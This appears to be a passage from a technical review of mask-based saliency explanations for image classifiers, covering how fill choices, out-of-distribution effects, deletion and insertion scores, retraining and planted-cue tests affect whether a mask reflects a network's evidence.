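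Disagreement does not prove that a mask is wrong either. In the three-pixel example, the masks made with black and grey fills marked different pixels, although the classifier was linear and could not react strangely to any fill. The way the masks disagree can suggest what to check next. If a region appears in the mask with grey but not with blur, its evidence may be a broad colour or shape that the blur left in place. In that case, a wider blur should bring the region into the mask. If a region appears with blur but not with grey, it may match the grey, and a fill of a contrasting colour would reveal this. A region that appears only with noise needs testing with new noise samples and with the mask moved elsewhere.

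## Measuring how unusual a masked image is to the model

If a noise patch lowers the robin score without covering the robin, the network may be reacting to how unnatural the picture is. This is hard to measure because "unnatural" can mean several things. An image may be improbable, meaning that photographers would almost never produce it. It may be far from the training images in the network's internal features, the numbers the network computes on the way to its class scores. Or the network may respond erratically to the image, giving a score that does not follow from the evidence left in it.

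A mask is misleading if the network responds erratically to the masked images. Erratic response is the hardest of the three properties to measure, because it requires knowing what score the network should give the remaining evidence. An image's improbability depends only on the data, but nobody has an exact formula for the probability of a photograph. Researchers often use feature distance as a proxy for both because it is easy to compute.

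The improbability of a masked image does not by itself determine how a model responds to it. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared two ResNet-50 networks that had been trained differently. When they covered many patches with the average colour, the standard network soon stopped predicting the original class. The other network, trained with heavy data augmentation, still predicted it confidently, even though the pictures were equally improbable in both cases. Patches cut from random training photographs were natural in themselves, but they made the probability of the original class fall steeply. Blücher and colleagues attribute this to the contradiction between the patches and the rest of the picture.

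### The nearest-neighbour distance

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, measure how far an image lies from the training data in the network's penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. They run every training image through the network, store its list of features φ(x), and divide each list by its length. They do the same for the image under test and compute its straight-line distance to every stored list:

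z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

r_k = the k-th smallest value of ‖z − z_i‖ over all training images i

An image counts as out-of-distribution if its r_k is above a threshold. The threshold is usually set so that 95 per cent of ordinary images fall below it, which requires no out-of-distribution examples.

For example, suppose a network has only two features, and three training images have the feature vectors (3, 4), (4, 3) and (7, 24). Dividing each vector by its length gives A = (0.6, 0.8), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0.28, 0.96). The robin photograph has features (6, 7), and a completely grey picture has features (9, 0).

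| Picture | Features after division | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | (0.65, 0.76) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| All grey | (1, 0) | 0.89 | 0.63 | 1.20 |

With k = 1, the robin scores 0.07 and the grey picture 0.63. If 95 per cent of ordinary photographs score below 0.25, only the grey picture is out-of-distribution.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold by computing the distance for each of n reference images, sorting the distances in ascending order, and taking number n · (1 − α), where α is the share of ordinary images that may be rejected. For 10,000 images and α = 0.05, this is the 9,500th distance. A reference image must not count as its own neighbour, or every distance will be zero at k = 1.

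The choice of k matters too. Picard and colleagues use k = 1, so a single blank frame among the training images could make a grey masked image look ordinary. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for one of their datasets. They also found that dividing each feature vector by its length was key to good results. Picard and colleagues seem to have skipped this step, since they describe the distance for an image whose features are all zero, and a vector of zeros can't be divided by its length. Distances from the two studies are therefore probably not on the same scale.

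The distance is a useful but imperfect detector of unusual images. Sun and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with images from five other datasets. The threshold that accepted 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images also accepted 29 per cent of the images from the other datasets. Training that groups images of the same class more tightly in feature space reduced this to 11 per cent. The test used whole images, so the error rate for masked photographs could differ.

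A mask can introduce artifacts even when the distance is small. The class scores are weighted sums of the penultimate features, so an image whose features nearly match those of a training image gets nearly the same scores. But an artifact could change the robin's features into those of a typical goldfinch. The network would then score the image like a real goldfinch photograph, and the distance would be small even though the mask had not removed the robin.

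### Deletion and insertion scores

Researchers often judge a saliency map by replacing pixels in the order that the map gives them. Let m_i be the mask that keeps the i highest-ranked of d pixels and replaces the others. The two standard scores are:

insertion = (1/d) · Σ_i f_c(Φ(x; m_i))

deletion = (1/d) · Σ_i f_c(Φ(x; 1 − m_i))

Insertion starts from the fill and adds the original picture's pixels, most important first, so a good map has a high score. Deletion starts from the original picture and replaces its pixels with the fill in the same order, so a good map has a low score. Picard and colleagues use the raw class score for f_c, while many other studies use the probability.

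An optimized mask with values near 0 and 1 does not rank the pixels it selects. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, note that this makes such masks less suitable for deletion and insertion. Adding up masks of several sizes can produce a ranking, with pixels in the smallest mask ranked highest. Fong and colleagues did this in 2019 to test whether masks point to the right object, using four masks with areas between 2.5 and 20 per cent of the image and smoothing the sum.

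### Eleven fills and their rankings

Picard and colleagues made saliency maps for a ResNet50 with more than fifteen methods and computed deletion scores on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. They repeated this with different fills from a set of eleven, which included flat colours, two kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. Two other fills break the picture into striped patterns and scramble either the patterns' strengths or their positions.

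On the ResNet50, the ranking of methods by deletion score changed greatly with the fill, while the ranking by insertion score changed much less. On a vision transformer, tested with nine fills and 6,000 maps, deletion was again unreliable, and insertion depended more on the fill than on the ResNet50.

Picard and colleagues computed the nearest-neighbour distance at each step of insertion and deletion. On average, about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images that were still in-distribution. The exact share depends on the cutoff chosen, since the distance grows gradually. Given this result, a steady ranking may not count in insertion's favour.

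The shape of the curves explains much of the difference. If a good map makes the class probability fall from 0.9 to 0 over the first 20 per cent of deletion, the whole deletion score comes from images that are at least 80 per cent intact. Suppose that, during insertion, the same map raises the probability to 0.9 by the time 10 per cent of the picture is restored, and it stays there. Nearly half of the insertion score then comes from images that are more than half fill.

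Picard and colleagues suspect that, whatever the fill, insertion gives higher scores to maps that make the image familiar to the model again in the fewest steps. That would explain the steady ranking, but the distance alone cannot confirm it, because a network may still respond sensibly to distant images, as the augmentation-trained ResNet-50 apparently did. The ranking could also be steady because some maps really are better at finding evidence.

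They also compared how far each fill moved the image from the training data with how much information it removed, measured by the fall in the network's raw scores. Fills that removed more information moved images further, and none of the standard fills did well on both measures. Part of this trade-off may come from using raw scores to measure information. The scores can fall because the evidence is gone, but also because the features respond weakly to an odd image. In the second case, the image's oddness increases both the measured distance and the measured information loss.

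The network also makes confident predictions for images that contain only fill. Insertion starts from such an image and deletion ends with one, so neither run has a neutral endpoint.

### Why a mask does well with its own fill

Rankings can depend on the fill even when the model is unaffected by how unusual the masked image is. In the earlier three-pixel example, with weights 4, 1 and −1, the best deletion order is 1, 2, 3 with a black fill and 2, 3, 1 with a mid-grey fill, because those orders begin with the largest drops in score.

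| Order of deletion | Deletion score with black | Deletion score with grey |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.17 | 2.33 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1.27 | 2.10 |

Each pixel order does better than the others when tested with the fill it was made for. Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. With a fill of zero, the best ranking sorts pixels by gradient times input, which here is the weight times the pixel value. Integrated gradients, covering one pixel at a time, and RISE all give this same ranking. RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the class probability the model gives the masked image.

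Their second result is that the plain gradient gives the best ranking when uniform noise between 0 and 1 is added to the pixel instead of replacing it. The sign in this proof appears to be wrong, because such noise raises each pixel by 0.5 on average, and raising a pixel with a positive weight increases the score. In the three-pixel example, adding noise to the pixels in order of their gradient gives an average deletion score of 4.87, while the reverse order gives a better score of 3.20. The plain gradient would be best if the noise darkened the pixels on average. Either way, when the fill changes every pixel by the same amount on average, the pixel values drop out and the ranking depends only on the weights.

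The experiments replaced pixels with noise, which this proof does not cover. For a linear classifier, replacing pixels with noise between 0 and 1 has the same average effect as replacing them with mid-grey (0.5), so the best ranking sorts pixels by weight times the difference between the pixel's value and 0.5.

For a linear classifier, the best deletion order with a fill r sorts pixels by w · (x − r), where w is a pixel's weight and x is its value. A mask search compares the same quantity with the area penalty λ, so a mask made with that fill contains exactly the pixels that come first in the deletion order. A good score with that fill shows that the search worked, but a poor choice of fill would give an equally good score.

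Blücher and colleagues measured, on a real network, how much a saliency map gains from being tested with the same fill used to make it. They built the maps from Shapley values, which give each patch its average contribution over many random sets of other patches. They made and tested the maps with different fills, scoring each by insertion minus deletion. When the test filled gaps with a simple algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels, maps made with the same algorithm scored 0.47 and maps made with the average colour scored 0.40. Maps made with the matching fill scored highest for three of the four test fills and fell just short of the highest score for the fourth.

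The mismatched maps still beat the best competing method, which scored 0.35, so the choice of fill gave an advantage but did not account for the whole lead. It makes sense to report an optimized mask's scores with at least one fill that the search did not use.

The 2026 method of Møller and colleagues directly trains a network to produce rankings that do well on insertion and deletion. For each training picture, it randomly chooses a fill of zero, a blur or random noise. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Higher scores are better.

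| Fill used in the test | Møller and colleagues | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The methods rank in the same order with all three test fills, although their scores change. This is mild evidence that large differences between methods can persist when the fill changes. However, the winning method was trained on all three fills, and the three methods' scores are so far apart that their order was unlikely to change. Shuffled pixels, or one of the other fills from Picard and colleagues, would have been a harder test.

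*Learn to Rank* (2026), which also trains a network on deletion and insertion, averages its scores over black, grey and blur fills. Averaging prevents one fill from deciding the result, but it can hide a method's poor score on one of them. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that harmless-looking changes to settings like these can greatly alter an evaluation's outcome, so someone could exploit them deliberately. It proposes to rank methods across many settings instead of one.

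### Subtracting what a random ranking would score

Replacing pixels lowers the class score even when a map gives no useful information about them. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) therefore compared maps with a random order of removal. Removing pixels in random order also loses information and creates odd images, so it shows how much of the decline has little to do with the map.

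Blücher and colleagues build a measure, R, on the same idea. They replace random patches of the image until none of the original is left, and R is the average probability of the original class over the whole run. They treat a high R as a sign that the network handles the fill well, and they found that the choice of fill affected R much more than the number or shape of the patches or the choice of network did.

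R is an imperfect measure of reliability because it is also high when the fill removes very little. A blur of width 1 would barely change the picture, so it would score almost perfectly. R is useful for comparing fills only after a separate check that they hide the object.

To compare maps, Blücher and colleagues use the difference between insertion and deletion, with the same fill for both. They call it the symmetric relevance gain:

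SRG = insertion − deletion = (insertion − R) + (R − deletion)

R cancels out, which helps because R limits how much a map can gain on either score. If R is 0.1, a perfect deletion run can beat a random one by only 0.1, while a perfect insertion run can beat it by 0.9. Using both scores avoids judging maps mainly by the one on which they can differ only slightly.

The test used 100 ImageNet pictures and 40 combinations of five fills, four patch sizes and two networks. Across these combinations, removing the most important patches first gave 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least important first gave 23. The combined score gave only 7, which differed in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. For one method, the variance of the score across the 40 combinations fell from 0.011 with the deletion score to 0.0005 with the combined score.

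Picard and colleagues repeated the test with ten fills and twelve methods on 14,000 maps, and found that the combined score still changed with the fill. They suggest that the 2024 study lacked fills that remove a lot of information. Testing twelve methods instead of a handful may also have contributed, since more methods have more chances to change rank. Subtracting a random baseline is still worthwhile, but it doesn't remove the need to choose the fill fairly.

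### Why small preservation masks are further from the training data

A deletion mask that covers 5 per cent of a 224-by-224-pixel image replaces about 2,500 pixels, while a preservation mask that keeps 5 per cent replaces about 47,700. All else being equal, the image produced by the preservation mask should be much further from the training data because most of it is fill, as in the early steps of insertion.

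The two-feature network shows the effect. Many convolutional networks average their features over all positions in the picture, so as a rough approximation, the features of a masked image are an average of those of the photograph and the fill, weighted by area. For masks of 10 per cent with a grey fill, this gives:

deletion: 0.9 · (6, 7) + 0.1 · (9, 0) = (6.3, 6.3)

preservation: 0.1 · (6, 7) + 0.9 · (9, 0) = (8.7, 0.7)

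The deletion image is at a distance of 0.14 from its nearest training image and the preservation image is at 0.56, compared with 0.07 for the untouched robin. The threshold is 0.25, so only the preservation image is out-of-distribution.

The distance also depends on how strongly the network responds to the fill. If a grey picture produced features of only (0.9, 0), the preservation image would have features (1.41, 0.7) and a distance of 0.18, below the threshold. The small piece of robin would then largely determine the direction of the features, even though most of the picture was fill.

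Blur may be an exception to the general pattern. Photographs with a sharp animal in front of a blurred background are common, so a preservation mask around the whole robin could produce a fairly ordinary picture. A blurred bird against a sharp background is rarer. A preservation mask that kept only the beak would lose this advantage.

Chang and colleagues saw fewer artifacts with the preservation objective than with the deletion objective, although small preservation masks usually create images further from the training data. Distance from the training data therefore does not predict which objective is more likely to produce artifacts.

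### When part of a picture scores higher than the whole

Fong and colleagues give an example in which most of the picture seems to hinder the model. They made preservation masks of different sizes for a photograph of a porcupine, using blur and the convolutional network VGG16. With about 15 per cent of the picture kept, the "porcupine" score was higher than for the untouched photograph. They used the raw score, so lower scores for other classes cannot explain the increase.

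One explanation is that the background contained evidence against a porcupine, and the blur removed it. This can happen even when the model behaves normally. In the three-pixel example, the third pixel counts against the class, so blackening it and keeping the other two raises the score from 2.7 to 2.9.

The blur could also have added evidence, because a sharp porcupine against a blurred background looks like a wildlife photograph taken with a long lens, and the network may associate that look with animals.

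The network may be overconfident on strange images. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a classifier of handwritten digits that gave 91 per cent confidence to an image of pure noise. The mask search makes this overconfidence more likely to matter, because it selects the highest-scoring image it can find. There are an enormous number of ways to keep 15 per cent of a picture, and some may score highly by accident.

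Fong and colleagues also report that for 98.45 per cent of ImageNet validation images, the score rose consistently as the mask grew. This is only weak evidence against erratic behaviour, because it covers only masks smaller than the one that first matches the original score and so leaves out the range in which part of a picture scores higher than the whole. They also used only six mask sizes, so a picture that reached its original score at 20 per cent had just two smaller masks to compare. And since a larger mask can usually keep what a smaller one kept and add something harmless, the search itself tends to produce a rising score.

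Changing the fill would help to separate these explanations. If the background was lowering the porcupine score, the score should stay higher with any fill that hides the background. If the increase came from the photographic look of the blur, it should disappear with a flat colour.

### Giving strange images less weight

Qiu and colleagues try to correct for strangeness by giving each masked image an inlier score between 0 and 1. They train an additional network to compare the image's features with a typical direction for each class, and take the highest similarity h. They then place h on a scale between the all-grey picture and the original:

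s = (h_masked − h_grey) / (h_original − h_grey)

Values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. If h is 0.2 for grey, 0.8 for the original and 0.5 for the masked image, then s = 0.5. The modified version of RISE multiplies each class probability by s before averaging the random masks, so unusual images contribute less to the map.

On ImageNet with a ResNet50, this correction improved the ordinary deletion score only from 0.116 to 0.113. On Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 classes, it made the score worse, from 0.187 to 0.212. The gains were larger on the paper's own version of deletion, where the VOC score improved from 0.120 to 0.083. But that version also multiplies probabilities by the inlier score, so the method and the test rest on the same assumptions. The correction helped more on the roughly 7 per cent of pictures for which RISE gives almost the same map regardless of content,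 improving their ordinary deletion score on ImageNet from 0.411 to 0.354.

The inlier score also doesn't separate how unusual an image is from how little evidence it contains for any class. If a skilled retoucher replaced the robin with blossom, the picture would be natural but might no longer resemble any of the classes. In that case, its similarity h would fall and the formula would count it as unusual.

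When a mask search for preservation uses such a weight, maximizing s · P_c rewards images that are both natural and high-scoring. For deletion, it is better to maximize s times the drop in probability than to minimize s · P_c, which the search could lower just by making the image stranger. Suppose the original probability is 0.9. One mask lowers it to 0.3 in a fairly natural image with s = 0.8, and another lowers it to 0.4 in a strange one with s = 0.2. Minimizing s · P_c would select the strange image, because the products are 0.24 and 0.08. The weighted drops are 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.10, so maximizing them would select the natural image.

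Qiu and colleagues run into a form of this problem when they adapt the sliding grey square. They compute a region's importance as the original probability minus s times the masked probability. If covering a region leaves the probability unchanged at 0.9 but s is 0.5, the region still gets an importance of 0.45.

### Training the classifier on erased images

Another approach is to train the classifier on masked images so that they are less unusual to it. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) divided images into 16 patches and continued training several networks on ImageNet, replacing one random patch with zeros in half of the images. They then erased the patch in each test image whose removal reduced accuracy most.

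| Network | Intact pictures, before | Intact pictures, after | Worst patch erased, before | Worst patch erased, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.9% | 41.9% | 54.0% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 72.1% | 36.4% | 46.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.4% | 82.7% | 57.9% | 64.6% |

For the ResNet-50, erasing the worst patch caused a drop of 34 percentage points before the extra training and 23 afterwards. This suggests that up to a third of the original drop came from the network's unfamiliarity with the hole, and the rest from missing information. The split is approximate, because the network may also have learned to make better use of the other patches. The vision transformer's drop shrank less, from 24 points to 18.

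After this training, the ranking of saliency methods hardly depended on the fill. Rankings with zeros correlated at 0.99 with those using random noise and at 0.96 with those using blur. These rankings look much more stable than the deletion rankings of Picard and colleagues, perhaps partly because Hesse and colleagues erase only one patch at a time. A similar test without the extra training gave a ranking that correlated at 0.89 with that of Hesse and colleagues, so the training changed the order of methods only somewhat.

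A retrained network is a different network from the one being explained, though the two may be similar. The probabilities that the original and retrained ResNet-50 gave to the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

To prepare a network for optimized masks, the areas erased in training would have to match the masks in size. One erased patch covers 6 per cent of the picture, which suits a small deletion mask but not a preservation mask that replaces 90 per cent. Hesse and colleagues place their patches at random so that the position of the hole is unrelated to the class. An optimized mask tends to follow the object, so a network trained on such masks could learn to recognize a robin from the shape of the hole. Using masks made for other, randomly chosen pictures would avoid this while keeping the sizes and shapes realistic.

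The 2026 methods of Møller and colleagues and *Learn to Rank* train the explaining network on masked images but leave the classifier unchanged, so they do not solve this problem. Original training may already have prepared some classifiers for such images, as the augmentation-trained ResNet-50 of Blücher and colleagues suggests. A report on a mask should therefore name the exact set of trained weights, because two ResNet-50s with different weights can respond differently to a grey patch.

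## Deciding whether a mask shows the model's evidence or its reaction to strange inputs

Researchers disagree about whether an unnatural masked image spoils an explanation. Some argue that a network's score for such an image means little because the network was never trained on anything like it. Others reply that the network is a fixed function, and that changing its inputs is the right way to learn how it works. The two sides are partly answering different questions, and several tests can help show which question a particular mask can be used to answer.

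### The case against unnatural inputs

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) starts from a basic assumption of machine learning, that a model is used on the same kind of data it was trained on. Masked images break this assumption. If the score falls, the mask may have removed informative pixels, or the network may be failing on an unfamiliar kind of picture.

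A preservation mask can exploit the same weakness to keep a score high. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) shows masks that keep as few pixels of a bird photograph as possible and replace the rest with random values. The kept pixels form a bird's head that is not in the photograph. The random values do not depend on the kept pixels, so a cluster of dark pixels stands out as a shape that the network can detect. A fill that matched the kept pixels would probably surround the cluster with more dark pixels, making the head disappear.

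Hase and colleagues also object to unnatural inputs, but they consider the argument about unclear causes too weak. They point out that for a single trained network, replacing the features clearly caused the drop in score. Asking what the score would have been if such inputs were familiar means asking about a different network, trained on different data.

Their own objection is based on people's expectation that an explanation will show how the network came to treat features as evidence, which should depend on its data and training. But scores for unfamiliar inputs, such as the placeholder symbol in their example, also reflect the network's design and random starting weights. An explanation based on these scores makes those influences look like learned evidence.

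### The reply, and a pixel that copies another

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend changing the inputs freely. They distinguish an object's real properties from the numbers fed into the model. Two properties of real robins may always vary together, but a researcher can change one number without the other, and the numbers cause the score. To measure the effect of some inputs, they fix those inputs and draw the others from ordinary data without regard to the fixed values, so the resulting combination may never occur in reality.

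Their main example has two features, which can be thought of as two pixels. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second always equals the first. The model outputs the value of the first pixel and ignores the second. The table shows the average output for a picture in which both pixels are 1, with an added column for a black fill.

| Pixels kept | Black fill | Fill drawn independently | Fill consistent with the kept pixels |
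|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a black or independent fill, only the first pixel affects the score, which is correct because the model ignores the second. The consistent fill never creates an impossible picture, but it restores the first pixel from the second. A preservation search that may keep only one pixel would therefore find either pixel equally good and could mark the second. A deletion search would have to replace both pixels before the score fell.

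Shapley values have the same problem. Measured relative to the average output of 0.5, they are 0.25 for each pixel with the consistent fill, but 0.5 for the first pixel and 0 for the second with the independent fill.

This also happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. When they filled in missing features consistently with the known ones, body mass index still received credit because it is correlated with features the model uses.

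### Models that differ only on impossible inputs

The copied pixel also shows a limit of the reply. A model that outputs the second pixel would fit the same data perfectly, so which pixel a network learns to use depends on its starting weights and training settings. Hase and colleagues worry about this situation, although a mask that marks the first pixel would still be correct about this network, which uses that pixel.

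Now consider a third model:

k(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − 3 · (x₁ − x₂)²

On real data the two pixels are equal, so the squared term is zero and k also outputs the first pixel. When both pixels are 1, the score is 1. Blackening the second pixel lowers it to −2, blackening the first lowers it to −3, and blackening both lowers it only to 0. A mask search with a black fill would find that both pixels matter a lot, and that replacing either one lowers the score more than replacing both.

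This describes the function accurately, because k does depend on the second pixel. But the squared term has no effect on any real picture, so the description would mislead someone who wants to know what drives the score in ordinary use. Unnatural inputs are therefore a problem only when the network's response to them comes from something that plays no part in its ordinary predictions. The original model responds sensibly to the same impossible pictures. A feature distance cannot distinguish these two cases, because the masked pictures are equally unusual in both.

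Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. An applicant refused a loan wants to know how the bank's model works, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response uses a model only to study the disease. In their genetic test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response. Filling in missing genes consistently with the known ones recovered more of the 40 than filling them in independently.

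Independent filling did better in their loan test, which replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with average values, in the order the explanation gave, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. But the test favours independent filling by construction. The model was a logistic regression, so each replacement changes the log-odds by the feature's weight times its distance from the average, and independent filling ranks features by exactly that quantity. Janzing and colleagues use the same quantity as the correct answer in their experiments with linear models, so those experiments also favour their method.

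Fong and Vedaldi wanted something between these positions. They define an explanation as a rule that predicts a network's response, and judge the rule by its average error over a distribution of images. If that distribution contains only real pictures, "the output follows the first pixel" and "the output follows the second pixel" are equally good rules. In practice, they change the inputs of a fixed network, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, but try to keep the changes plausible. The result describes the network's normal operation only if the network responds to the changed pictures much as it does to ordinary ones. Otherwise, it still describes the network, but not how it normally operates.

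The question is still open. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey from July 2026, describes scores for off-manifold inputs as extrapolation and recommends restricting changes to those that produce plausible inputs. Yet its default for tabular data is independent filling, which can create implausible inputs. It also lists the model as "undefined" away from the data, which is too strong, because a network returns a definite score for any grid of numbers, even if training may have done little to constrain that score. Wäldchen and colleagues note that someone can alter a network's behaviour on unnatural inputs without changing it on ordinary ones.

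### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It ranks the pixels of every training and test picture with a saliency method, replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour, and trains networks from scratch on the altered pictures. Because these networks have seen such replacements during training, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information. Hooker and colleagues trained five ResNet-50 networks for each method and each share of pixels.

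An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.7 per cent of intact ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 0.5 per cent when 90 per cent of the pixels were removed at random. Networks trained on pictures degraded in this way reached 63.5 per cent, so retraining recovered 63 of the 76 points lost.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites this study as showing that unnatural inputs can "entirely" explain a saliency map's apparent success. Hooker and colleagues write only that a drop in accuracy "might" come from the shift in distribution, and 13 points of the loss remained after retraining. Retraining recovered 83 per cent of the loss, but that figure is for scattered pixels, whose neighbours preserve much of the information. When Hesse and colleagues erased a single large patch, extra training recovered only about a third of the loss. The share could be very different again for a compact mask.

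When the test removed pixels in the order a saliency method ranked them, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random order. Two methods that use the average squared gradient or the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the image did much better. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on optimized masks, using the 2019 method and CIFAR-10. The masks did slightly better than two methods that measure how much information each region carries, but one of those methods did about as well as the masks after its maps were smoothed.

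The test may reward compact masks, because a solid hole removes a whole part of the object, while scattered holes let a retrained network infer the missing pixels from their neighbours. The shape of a hole can also reveal the class, which would make a good mask look worse.

The main objection is that retraining creates a new model. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the test measures how well a method finds the key features of a dataset more than how well it explains a particular model. In the copied-pixel example, removing the first pixel from every picture and retraining would produce a model that uses the second. Accuracy would stay perfect, so the test would rate the first pixel as unimportant, even though it was the only one the original model used. Hooker and colleagues recognize this problem and remove different shares of the pixels, so that accuracy falls once all the copies are gone.

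An artificial dataset in the same study shows the difference between the two models more clearly. Each example has 16 features:

x = a · z/10 + d · η + ε/10

The label depends on whether z is positive, and only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features contain information about the label. The shared disturbance η affects all 16 features by different amounts, d, and ε is independent noise. Hooker and colleagues first removed the other 12 features. The original least-squares model quickly lost accuracy, but retrained models lost none until all 12 were gone.

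They treat the early loss as a false alarm, but the formula for the least-squares weights shows that the original model generally does use the 12 features to estimate η and subtract it from the other four. The retrained models can cancel much of η using the four informative features alone. Both results are correct, but only the test without retraining describes the original model. Similarly, a classifier might use a white wall behind a robin to judge the colour of the light. Replacing the wall could then change the score for a good reason, even though the wall by itself provides no information about the species.

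Retraining is also a weak test of preservation masks. When Hooker and colleagues kept the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, all the saliency methods gave similar accuracies, because a new network could learn from a small part of each picture no matter how that part was chosen.

### Training on masked inputs from the start

Researchers can also explain a network that saw masked inputs during training. Hase and colleagues trained text classifiers this way by adding a copy of each training example that had the same label but kept only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words. Across six datasets, accuracy on intact text fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average. Accuracy on text with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points in a separate comparison, and the differences between several ways of removing words almost disappeared.

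Hase and colleagues searched for the words whose removal most reduced a model's confidence on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. The best search lowered confidence by 73 points on ordinary models and by 48 on models trained with masked text. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set of words that pushes confidence to an extreme. If the same is true of images, part of a deletion mask's success on an ordinary classifier comes from the classifier's reaction to a strange input.

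Another part of that difference may come from a change in what the model uses. Ideally, a classifier trained on masked examples learns to estimate the probability of the label given the visible features. In the copied-pixel example, it would learn to use the second pixel whenever the first was hidden. Masked training makes the scores for partial inputs more meaningful by teaching the model to use backup evidence. This helps someone who can still choose which model to deploy, but it does not explain a model already in use.

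The loss in performance also depends on the task. Wäldchen and colleagues trained networks to play Connect Four while hiding the colours of some pieces. The input still showed which squares were occupied, so a hidden colour was clearly marked as missing. The table shows how well the networks played against a search program that simulates 1,000 games before each move, and how many moves they predicted correctly in a 41-move game between two perfect players.

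| Colours hidden in training | Games won | Correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 39 |
| Up to half | 66.0% | 39 |
| Up to all | 46.9% | 29 |

Connect Four is an extreme case, since the colour of one piece can decide a game. In images, by contrast, Wäldchen and colleagues warn that hiding random pixels removes little information, because a network can infer them from their neighbours. Larger holes would help, and a separate input channel could mark which pixels are missing so that a grey fill is not confused with a grey object. Even then, a search may find masks that are quite unlike the random ones used in training.

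### Planting a cue in a known place

A mask is easier to judge if the location of the evidence is known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a test for text classifiers in which the tester adds a shortcut to the training data, such as a word that predicts the label. The tester confirms that the trained model uses the word, then checks whether an explanation ranks it near the top.

For images, a tester could paste a small sticker at a random position on half of a set of photographs and train a network to detect it. The rest of each photograph is then unrelated to the label. Because training includes pictures with and without the sticker, the tester can confirm, without any unnatural inputs, that the network uses it. A sticker of 16 × 16 pixels covers about 0.5 per cent of a 224 × 224 picture. A randomly placed mask covering 5 per cent of the picture would cover 5 per cent of the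 sticker on average, while a good mask of the same size should cover nearly all of it.

Repeating the search with several fills shows which ones can find the sticker. The sticker needs several colours that differ from the fills, because a search cannot detect a pixel that matches its fill. If masks made with a noise fill often miss the sticker while those made with a grey fill find it, the noise is probably causing artifacts.

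The tester must confirm that the network uses the planted cue. In the genetic test of Chen and colleagues, the 40 planted genes determined the response, but a model could still predict it partly from other genes that vary with them. An explanation that ranked those other genes highly would then describe the model accurately but look wrong in the test.

One weakness of the test is that a sticker is small, sharp and unlike most natural evidence, so a blur that erases it may leave the broad orange patch of a robin's breast intact. A more realistic version would put the sticker on 90 per cent of robin photographs and 5 per cent of the others, so that the network could use both the sticker and the bird, but the correct mask would then be less certain. Both versions train a new network, so success shows that the search and fill can find this kind of evidence but does not show that they found the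 right evidence in the original network.

### Repeating the mask on other networks

Measuring how much a mask depends on the network's random starting weights requires training several networks with the same design and data from different starting weights. Rerunning the mask search from another random start only tests how much the mask depends on where the search began. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists uncertainty about the trained network as an open problem, because explanations usually treat that network as the only one training could have produced.

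Hase and colleagues trained ten models for each dataset and setting. Their results give only mixed support to the idea that masked training reduces the influence of the starting weights. With their best search method, the margin of error for the deletion score was smaller after masked training on all five datasets in their main comparison. On Evidence Inference, a set of medical questions, the margin shrank from 9.8 points to 3.9. But the margin for the preservation score grew on four of the five datasets. These margins also include variation between test examples, so they do not isolate the effect of the starting weights.

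A more direct test would give the same masked images to five separately trained networks. The probabilities below, for a robin photograph, are invented.

| Image | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Bird covered with blur | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Bird covered with noise | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

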